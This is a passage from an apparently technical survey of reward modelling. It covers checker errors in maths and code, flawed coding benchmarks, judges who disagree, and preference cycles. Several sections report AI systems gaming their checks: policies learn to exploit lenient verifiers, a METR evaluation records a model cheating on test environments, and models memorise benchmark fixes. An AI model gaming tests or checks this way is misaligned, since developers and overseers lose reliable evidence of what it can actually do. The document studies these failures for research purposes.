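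A good fit is therefore no evidence that the scores measure the right thing. Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't help if the same checker labelled them. A developer needs independent evidence, such as a sample of accepted and rejected responses that a person or a more careful checker has regraded. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

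### Errors in checking mathematics

Programs that match final answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs on solutions by a strong open model, with GPT-4o's judgement as the reference. Over 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but the programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder datasets. A program may fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. *TinyV* (2025) lists smaller differences, such as an extra space in a formula or a plus sign before infinity.

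Wrongly rejected answers matter more as the policy improves. Suppose a checker rejects 14% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. If the policy is right 20% of the time, about 3% of the rejected responses are right. If it is right 80% of the time, 36% are. More than a third of the training pairs would then have two right responses, and notation would decide which one wins. Huang and colleagues found that the rejection rate also rises with stronger models, so the real trend may be steeper. AceMath takes wrong solutions only from the lowest-scoring ones, which gives some protection.

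In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured the problem without a judge. Xin rewrote known answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and counted how often four checker configurations accepted the rewritten answers. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, and two configurations of one library disagreed on half of the cases. With that library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so many of them would be easy to fix. These figures don't measure how often checkers reject correct answers in training, because real responses contain the rewrites in different proportions.

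Xin also found wrong acceptances that an average would hide. One checker allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the right answer was 10,000 or more. A scorer trained on its verdicts would learn to require exact answers only for small numbers.

A language model used in place of the matching program also makes errors, including accepting wrong answers. In a sample of 500 MATH problems in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. One of the 52 gave a probability as 0.028672 where the answer key had the equivalent fraction 448/15625. A language model checker rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, so about half of its verdicts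 were wrong.

Even a flawless comparison of final answers doesn't check the working. The earlier response, for example, reached 400 through two mistakes that cancelled out. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such solutions into types. Some infer a general rule from a few cases. Some make an error that doesn't affect the final answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. In "miracle steps", the right expression appears after invalid working with no derivation.

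How serious this is depends on the developer's goal. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) counts a solution as correct only if every step is. By that rule, all 24 solutions that *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined would fail, since each had a right final answer but an error somewhere in the reasoning. However, eight of the errors were in an exploratory attempt or were repaired by the model itself, seven concerned side claims, and seven were slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. Such errors therefore matter much less to a developer who wants sound arguments than to one who wants flawless text, though 24 solutions are too few to generalise from.

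A language model that reads a whole solution may still judge it largely by the final answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions and had three models judge them. The models accepted between 90% and 98% of the untouched solutions, and errors that left the final answer right barely lowered those rates. Two of the three models accepted far fewer solutions when the final answer was wrong. When the wrong value was also carried through the whole solution, their acceptance rates rose to 25% and 54%, even though these solutions contained more incorrect mathematics.

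### Errors in tests for code

A test suite can accept wrong programs if it has too few cases, and it can reject correct ones if it checks for details the task never stated. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP accepted 15.3% of sampled programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set had also rejected some correct programs.

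OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks give the most detailed account of strict tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check the fix. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks (27.6%) that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

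| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks, % |
|---|---|
| Tests demand particular implementation details | 35.5 |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8 |
| Other | 5.1 |

In one task, the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description. A program that solves the problem but uses another name fails, so the tests partly measure whether the programmer guessed the name. Preference pairs built from the test results would fit the Bradley-Terry model well enough, but the score would partly reflect that guess.

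The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason a model fails. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. It would have skipped a task with the opposite flaw, where the tests accept almost anything, because o3 would have solved that task every time.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and in July 2026 published an audit of that too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used an automated filter to examine all 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them. The filter flagged 286 tasks, and two reviews then examined only those. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, which is 27.4% of the full set. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken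 and has withdrawn its recommendation. Unlike the earlier figure, this estimate covers the whole public set, but it counts every task the filter did not flag as sound.

The second audit also covered tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers judged this to be the main issue in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review, so careful reviewers disagree about when a test checks enough.

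The best reported pass rate on these 731 tasks was 80.3%. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 72.6%. At least 7.7 points of the 80.3 must then come from tasks judged broken, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. Memory is a real possibility on the older benchmark, where OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. A model that remembers the fix also knows the function name the tests require.

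### How optimisation finds the gap

Optimisation can make checker errors more common than they were in a fixed set of responses, because it favours responses that pass, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a policy solves a programming problem in 5% of attempts, and in another 1% writes a wrong program that passes. If training with a KL penalty reaches its optimal policy, the probability of every passing program rises by the same factor. Once nearly everything the policy writes passes, about 17% of its programs are wrong programs that pass, up from 1%. On a harder problem that the policy solves in only 0.1% of attempts, the same 1% of false passes grows to 91%.

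Training can go further than this arithmetic, because a trick often works on many problems, while a solution usually works on only one. Egashira and colleagues added known errors to an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers, then trained two small models with it. Random errors delayed learning, and so did systematic rejections, even extreme ones. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

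Systematic acceptance of wrong answers did more harm. When the checker also accepted answers close to the right one, it soon accepted nearly all of the model's wrong answers, and improvement stalled. In other runs, the checker accepted any response that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and do the sum as before, and its accuracy levelled off early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% for that run, compared with 85.6% with the exact checker.

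The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict how well the trained model did. Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept nearly right answers on only one side of the true value, which halved the accepted range. The checker then made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because the reward now pushed every estimate in one direction. Huang and colleagues found that some language-model checkers that were more accurate on a fixed test set were easier to exploit in training.

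False passes don't always become more common during training. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, lenient MBPP tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not increase over 800 steps. The survey's explanation is that an error does the most harm when the policy can find it and trigger it at will. The policy has nothing to learn from a bug that slips past one problem's tests by chance.

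More capable systems can also deliberately look for gaps between the check and the goal. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate for Sol depends on how one scores the cheating attempts.

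| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | not given |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measure. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The evaluation measured a finished model, so it doesn't establish that training caused the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect the rate. It does show that results can depend heavily on the definition of a pass, since the same attempts give results that differ by a factor of more than 20. A reward model trained on these attempts would likewise learn to favour or avoid cheating depending on whether the developer labelled the cheating attempt in each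 pair as preferred or rejected.

### Stronger tests and formal proofs

There is evidence that better checks narrow the gap between passing a check and solving the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that inspected 16 sampled programs per task to find lenient test suites. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrong acceptances. In another study, tightening the graders for AI agents cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the task success rate.

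A developer can also have a model search for weaknesses. In *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026), the same language model alternates between writing programs and writing inputs designed to break them. The programs that survive become training data. For a model with 4 billion parameters, accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 32.4% to 37.5%, compared with 33.2% for a rival method that trains on tests with expected outputs. But the 7-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than the rival on MBPP (28.8% against 29.5%). The new inputs also come without expected outputs, so they can reveal a crash or an endless loop but not a program that runs normally but returns the wrong answer.

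Adding tests can make a suite reject more correct programs if some of the tests are wrong. If each test has a 1% chance of rejecting a correct program, independently of the others, a suite of 20 rejects 18% of correct programs and a suite of 100 rejects 63%. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected even the reference solution. Even a large suite of output tests doesn't measure efficiency, readability or security unless someone makes them part of the task.

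Formal proof narrows the gap most for mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows, so a proof with cancelling mistakes or miracle steps can't pass. In one study in the survey, a model trained on its own most common answers when a Lean proof supported them. It averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56% from training on the known answers.

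Lean certifies the formal statement, but someone still has to translate the problem into it. Any claim about whole numbers that are both even and odd has a valid proof, because no such numbers exist, but proving it doesn't solve the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings, including empty statements like this one and others that are impossible to prove. In the study with the Lean requirement, a language model did the translating, and about 15% of the answers that passed were still wrong, even though each proof was valid for the statement the checker was given.

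## More than one criterion or more than one kind of judge

The Bradley-Terry model can still hold when judges use several criteria. Suppose every judge gives a program up to 3 points for correctness and up to 1 point for readability, then compares the totals with logistic error. The total is a single score, so the model fits exactly. Any other rule that turns the criteria into one number also works, provided all the judges use the same rule.

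The rule can also differ between prompts. Judges may value brevity in the answer to a factual question and detail in a tutorial. A reward model can accommodate this because it takes the prompt as input and only needs to compare scores for responses to the same prompt. Problems arise when the weights change between those comparisons, either because people with different priorities make them or because different features decide different pairs, as in the earlier run-time example.

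### Judges with different priorities

Suppose program A is correct and readable, B is correct but hard to read, and C is wrong and hard to read. Half the judges look only at readability and the other half only at correctness. Each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model, with a score gap of 3 if two programs differ on the group's criterion and zero if they don't. The table gives the probability that the first program in each pair wins.

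| Pair | Readability judges | Correctness judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.726 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.726 |
| A and C | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |

The Bradley-Terry model predicts 0.876 for A against C from the two probabilities of 0.726, well below the true 0.953. If every judge instead gave half weight to each criterion, the gaps would be 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and the probabilities 0.818, 0.818 and 0.953, which satisfy the cycle condition. The model therefore still holds when each judge averages the criteria, but not when we average the votes of judges who weight them differently.

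The error here is modest, and the model still ranks the items correctly. When each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores of neighbouring items are 1.18 apart. The model therefore predicts that the better item is preferred with probability 0.765 between neighbours and 0.914 between the extremes.

Judges who share a criterion can still differ in how reliably they apply it. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The task has one objective criterion, but the slope of each person's logistic curve ranged from 0.45 for the least reliable to 2.70 for the most reliable. In a pool split equally between judges like these two, the better of two items one unit apart wins 77.4% of the time. Bradley-Terry then predicts 92.1% for items two units apart, but the true figure is 85.3%. The prediction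 is too high here and too low in the table. Pooling these judges still can't reverse a majority, because each of them picks the better item more often than not.

Disagreement between judges does no harm when their biases are independent Gumbel variables, as in the usual justification of the model. The biases of the judges in the table aren't independent, because a judge who marks B down for being hard to read also marks C down.

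With three groups of judges, majority preferences can form a cycle, as they did among the three run-time tests, even if each judge is consistent.

### What the fitted score means

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity or the criterion the judge was asked to apply. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fit to data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a score from voting theory that here means a response's average probability of beating the others.

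The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and scores that can take any value. A small penalty on large scores keeps the fit finite. The argument is simplest without the penalty. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because otherwise moving its score up or down would lower the loss. A response with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual win rates. In the example above, A's average win rate is 0.839 under both the true and the fitted probabilities.

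The Borda count can disagree with the majority. If 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, all without errors, B has the highest Borda count even though most judges prefer A.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.2 |

The fit puts B first, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. This may be reasonable for a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer, because every judge ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last. The Borda count also produces a ranking, possibly with ties, when majority preferences are circular.

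One objection is that the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A beats B 60% of the time and gets the higher score. The winner therefore depends on which other responses the developer sampled. If they include many slightly worse versions of B, B wins every comparison with them. Sampling more responses can't change the order in this way when every judge ranks them by correctness alone.

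A second objection is that the Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers usefulness by one unit for each of the 80% of users who are wealthy and raises it by ten for each of the others. Average usefulness rises by 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving the information out. Training on numerical ratings with squared error would recover the average instead, but only if one person's units mean the same as another's, which is a strong assumption.

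Judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A falsely rank B last, B's average falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A comes first with 0.6. A developer who hires annotators may have little reason to worry about this, but one who collects votes from users with a stake in the outcome has reason to.

In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) make the choice of ranking rule explicit when they rank language models. Besides the Borda count and a Bradley-Terry fit to the log-odds, they include rank centrality, which scores each item by the share of time a judge would spend on it if the judge kept moving from the current item to others that beat it. In the example above, these shares are 43% for A, 35% for B and 22% for C, so A ranks first, whereas B ranks first under the Borda count. Frauen and colleagues note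 that no ranking method is best by every standard. When judges disagree, choosing a loss function therefore amounts to choosing a voting rule.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the conflict without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. Penalising responses with widely spread scores also made the reward model much less likely to give the higher score to the output of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The developer still has to decide how much a wide spread should count against a response.

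### Code judged on five criteria

Code is a good domain for testing how much a correctness score misses. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) assembled about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. In each pair, one program is better than the other on one of five criteria. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each reward model scored the better program higher. AceCodeRM is the reward model from Zeng and colleagues' AceCoder project, and Skywork is the general-purpose model from which Zhu and colleagues trained CodeScaler.

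| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.48 | 55.54 | 60.55 | 59.44 | 57.62 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.67 | 57.91 | 40.48 | 46.36 | 49.55 |
| Skywork 8B | 87.25 | 64.63 | 71.63 | 75.05 | 74.97 |
| CodeScaler 8B | 87.42 | 61.27 | 72.32 | 73.45 | 73.26 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.75 | 83.65 | 92.04 | 86.06 | 93.34 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.27 | 84.95 | 95.16 | 87.59 | 94.55 |

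On the other four criteria, AceCodeRM-32B does little or no better than chance, which would score 50%. It gave the less memory-efficient program the higher score in 172 of 289 pairs. The smaller version did better on every criterion except speed, so the choice of training data alone does not explain the 32B result. CodeScaler's further training on correct and incorrect programs changed Skywork's results on the other criteria by between −3.4 and +0.7 points. Training on correctness alone left most of Skywork's general preferences intact but did not add to them.

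The Themis models also use the Bradley-Terry loss, along with two penalty terms. Paul and colleagues trained them on more than 350,000 pairs of programs covering all five criteria. In 65% of the training examples, an instruction named the relevant criterion. In another 20%, it listed all five, and the rest had no instruction. The model gives each program a single score for a given criterion, and changing the criterion can change how the programs rank.

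Most of the improvement came from training on examples of all five criteria rather than from the instructions. An 8B version trained without instructions averaged 87.88% across the benchmark, compared with 89.78% for the full version. A version trained only on correctness pairs averaged 78.61%, though that comparison also changes the amount of training data. The instructions helped most with readability, where they raised accuracy from 82.05% to 86.06%.

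A single score without instructions did almost as well on five criteria as a score that was given the criterion to use, probably because of how the benchmark was built. Many of the pairs come from changes that programmers made to real projects, and Paul and colleagues removed changes that served several purposes. If every criterion has a positive weight, a weighted sum ranks the faster program higher when two programs differ only in speed, and the more secure one higher when they differ only in security. One fixed set of weights can therefore rank every such pair correctly.

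A pair of programs tests a conflict between criteria only if each program is better on a different criterion. For example, a fast program might rely on an obscure trick that a slower, more readable one avoids. If a benchmark labelled this pair on both criteria, a single score would contradict one of the labels whichever program it ranked higher. The Themis benchmark probably contains some hidden conflicts, because a change made for speed can also make code harder to read. But each pair is labelled on only one criterion, so the results can't distinguish a conflict from an ordinary mistake. The benchmark measures how well a scorer recognises each quality, but provides little evidence of how it trades one against another.

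Adding the other criteria did not noticeably harm judgements of correctness. On Python contest problems, Themis-RM-8B's ranking of 40 programs per problem had a median correlation of 0.439 with the test results, compared with 0.440 for CodeScaler.

The main drawback of conditioning on a criterion is that a developer who has to choose one program overall needs a way to combine five scores. When programs for the same prompt are compared by a weighted sum, the per-prompt constants cancel, but the scales do not. If correctness labels are more certain than readability labels, the correctness scores will be further apart and count for more, whether or not the developer wants that. Paul and colleagues merged the weights of five models, each trained on one criterion, and the merged model averaged only 77.07%. They suggest that differences in scale explain the poor result.

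### Training on comparisons and ratings together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, keep one overall score but make the network learn about separate qualities as well. Their method, SMORM, puts two small output layers on the same language model. One produces a single score and learns from preference pairs. The other predicts ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The total loss is

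loss = Bradley-Terry loss on pairs + squared error on ratings

Because both parts train the same underlying network, training on the ratings can make the single score depend less on superficial features. Zhang and colleagues tested this with prompts from a different source than the training data, using a larger reward model as the judge of quality. With several earlier methods, some responses got high scores from the method's own reward model but not from the judge. This happened less with SMORM, both in best-of-n selection with up to 405 responses and in reinforcement learning. SMORM's single score alone did about as well as the average of both outputs, so the ratings were mainly useful during training. Because the judge was itself a reward model with one score, the experiment tests resistance to over-optimisation rather than the handling of conflicting priorities.

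The paper also proves that a high single score guarantees a minimum average predicted rating. The proof assumes that the score and the average are positively related across the data, which is reasonable when the criteria mostly agree. The guarantee is weak where the criteria conflict, because an answer rated 4 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness has the same average as one rated 2 for each.

SMORM needs only one pass through the network, but ratings are expensive to collect from people and less reliable when they come from a language model. The alternative of averaging two separately trained models did worse in best-of-n selection than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because the ratings model had too little data.

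Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both comparisons and ratings for the same responses, so the two kinds of training can be compared directly. On the mathematics and code part of RewardBench, plain Bradley-Terry training reached 97.9% and training on five ratings reached 95.1%. On difficult chat comparisons, ratings did better, with 85.5% against 80.3% for Bradley-Terry. This pattern is expected if comparisons suit single-axis tasks, but it is weak evidence. Adding a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss lowered the mathematics and code result to 94.8%, a drop as large as the one from switching to ratings. The mathematical pairs also have the differences in style that Kim and colleagues criticised.

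Combining the two kinds of data worked best overall. Starting Bradley-Terry training from a model that had learned to predict helpfulness ratings raised the average from 91.5% to 92.7%, or from 92.7% to 93.7% when training also gave more weight to stronger preferences.

### Test outcome first, behaviour second

If one criterion always takes priority, a developer can keep a single score without choosing exact weights. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, do this for coding agents, which search and edit a project over many steps before a test suite checks the result. They compare two attempts only if both passed or both failed. A failed attempt with a better debugging process can then rank above another failed attempt, but never above one that passed.

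The model under training does the comparing. For each pair of failed attempts, it reads summaries of the actions and their results, together with a known correct fix, and decides which attempt made more useful progress. It also says whether its preference is slight, clear or strong. A Bradley-Terry fit, weighted by these strengths, gives each attempt a score. The method then converts the scores to values q between −1 and 1, ignoring small differences, and sets the reward as follows:

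- 1 + a₁q for an attempt that passed
- a₀q for an attempt that failed

Passing attempts always score higher than failed ones if a₀ + a₁ is less than 1. In the main experiments, a₀ was 0.15 and a₁ was 0, so failed attempts scored between −0.15 and 0.15 and every passing attempt scored 1. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three evaluation runs.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | With ranking | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests only | With ranking |
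|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.11 | 8.67 |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.33 | 8.11 |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.67 | 8.56 |

The gains are small but appear in all six comparisons. Random rewards of the same size gave 30.9% in the first setting, so the content of the rankings seems to matter. The reported standard deviations, between 0.2 and 1.7 points, reflect chance variation in the evaluation but not variation between training runs.

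Ranking the passing attempts as well gave 33.1% instead of 33.2%. The extra judgements rewarded targeted fixes and careful checking, but the benchmark only counts passes, so they may still have been useful. Finding out would require assessing the quality of the passing programs.

The method requires a known fix for each training task and extra calls to the model, such as 20 comparisons when eight attempts have the same outcome. The bounds also protect less than they appear to when all eight attempts fail, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the small differences between rewards. Methods that only subtract an average keep the extra rewards small.

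### Models that allow cycles

All the remedies so far produce an order for any given criterion or rule. If the judgements themselves form a circle, representing them requires more than one number per response. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe a general preference model that gives each response a list of numbers. With two numbers per response, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, the rule is

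log-odds(A beats B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the two responses changes the sign. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Other values allow cycles. If A, B and C are drawn as arrows from the centre of a circle, 120 degrees apart and each about 1.27 long, every log-odds around the circle is 1.386, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example.

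With longer lists of numbers, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise probabilities. It also takes little compute to run, because the network reads each response only once. A model that reads two responses together can represent cycles too, but comparing every pair of 16 responses requires 120 readings instead of 16.

Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on test data they built to contain cycles, where Bradley-Terry did no better than guessing. This shows that their model can learn cycles, but not that ordinary preference data contain many of them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates the part of the preferences that has a consistent order from the part that cycles.

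A more flexible preference model is at a disadvantage when the true preferences have a consistent order, as they do for right and wrong answers to a mathematics problem. Paul and colleagues point out that models that read pairs of responses can give circular preferences simply because they are inconsistent. A model that must give each response one score would average out such errors, whereas a more flexible one may learn them.

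Allowing cycles also means that there may be no best response to select. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) describes the usual solution, which treats training as a game between two policies. The goal is a policy that maximises its chance of winning against its strongest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls a von Neumann winner. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays each option a third of the time and wins half of its games against any opponent. In the earlier example with a 60% majority, it always chooses A, whereas the Borda count favours B.

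Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a score, because each policy's best choice depends on what the other does. When a checker judges the responses, this extra work has no benefit in the ideal case. Even if coin flips decide ties, the response with the highest pass probability has a better than even chance of beating any other, so the equilibrium policy always chooses it, as a score-maximising policy would.

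Policies can form a cycle even when their responses don't. The earlier example of three programs with uncertain test counts uses the same numbers as an example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). There, three policies produce whole numbers at random, and the larger number wins. The policies form a cycle, but the numbers are ordered by size, and a policy that always produces 9 never loses. So a cycle on a leaderboard of language models doesn't show that individual answers need more than one score.

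### Testing whether one score is enough

If the probabilities are known, the cycle condition directly tests whether one score per response can fit them. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1.4 for A over C. One score per response would require 2 for A over C, so the sum around the triangle is 0.6 instead of zero. The least-squares fit spreads this 0.6 evenly over the three pairs.

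| Pair | Actual log-odds | Best scores give | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.2 |

The squares of the unexplained parts add up to 0.12, and the squares of the actual log-odds add up to 3.96. The ratio, about 3%, is the cyclic share, which is the part of the preferences that no set of scores can represent. The cyclic share is 100% for rock-paper-scissors and 3.4% for the judges who looked at readability or correctness.

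A small cyclic share means that little is lost on average. Here, the average loss rises by only about 0.004. Some pairs can still be in the wrong order, however. If the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.7 for A over C, the cyclic share is 3.6%, but the best-fitting scores put B slightly above A. This reversal matters little in practice because A beats B only 52.5% of the time.

Xing measured the cyclic share in votes from Chatbot Arena, with 32 language models as the items. He removed ties and then kept only the 74 pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, so that the win rates would be reliable. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Sampling noise produces some apparent cycles even when no real ones exist, so he simulated votes from the best Bradley-Terry fit 2,000 times. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of them were as large as the observed share. The evidence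 for real cycles weakened when he counted ties as half-wins.

These results suggest that a single score loses very little when ranking whole models, even for chat, but they don't show this for individual responses. Averaging over many prompts can hide cycles on particular prompts, and can also create cycles if models have different strengths in different subjects.

Preference data with one comparison per pair can't show whether one score per response is enough. If three judges each compare a different pair from the triangle above, their results form a circle 16.4% of the time. If the log-odds exactly matched those given by the best scores, the results would form a circle 16.0% of the time. Circular results are therefore common even when one score is enough, and their frequency hardly changes when it isn't.

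The direction of the circle is more informative. When the cycle condition holds, "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is exactly as likely as the reverse. In this example, the probabilities are 10.6% and 5.8%. But one comparison per pair gives at most one circle for each set of three responses. A developer can't add up the directions from different prompts, because the labels A, B and C have no common meaning across them.

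Comparing the same pairs repeatedly solves this by providing an estimate of each win rate, but each pair needs about 180 comparisons before a sum of 0.6 is twice its standard error. A developer can use fewer per pair by combining many prompts, as long as the analysis subtracts the cycles that noise alone would produce, as Xing's simulation does.

The data also need at least three responses per prompt. HelpSteer2-Preference has three to five annotators for most pairs but only two responses to each prompt, so it has no triangles, meaning sets of three responses all compared with each other. Its developers also filtered out pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear overall preference, which raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.489 to 0.878. This filtering probably makes the training data cleaner, but it removes much of the evidence about different kinds of judges.

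Even with only two responses, a developer can detect that judges have different priorities by recording who made each choice and asking some people to judge the same pair again. For programs A and B in the first example, two different judges agree 60% of the time, while a judge who sees the pair twice makes the same choice 70% of the time. If all judges had the same priorities and made independent errors, the two figures would be equal. The second judgement has to come after people have forgotten their first answer, because remembering it would also make them more likely to repeat it.
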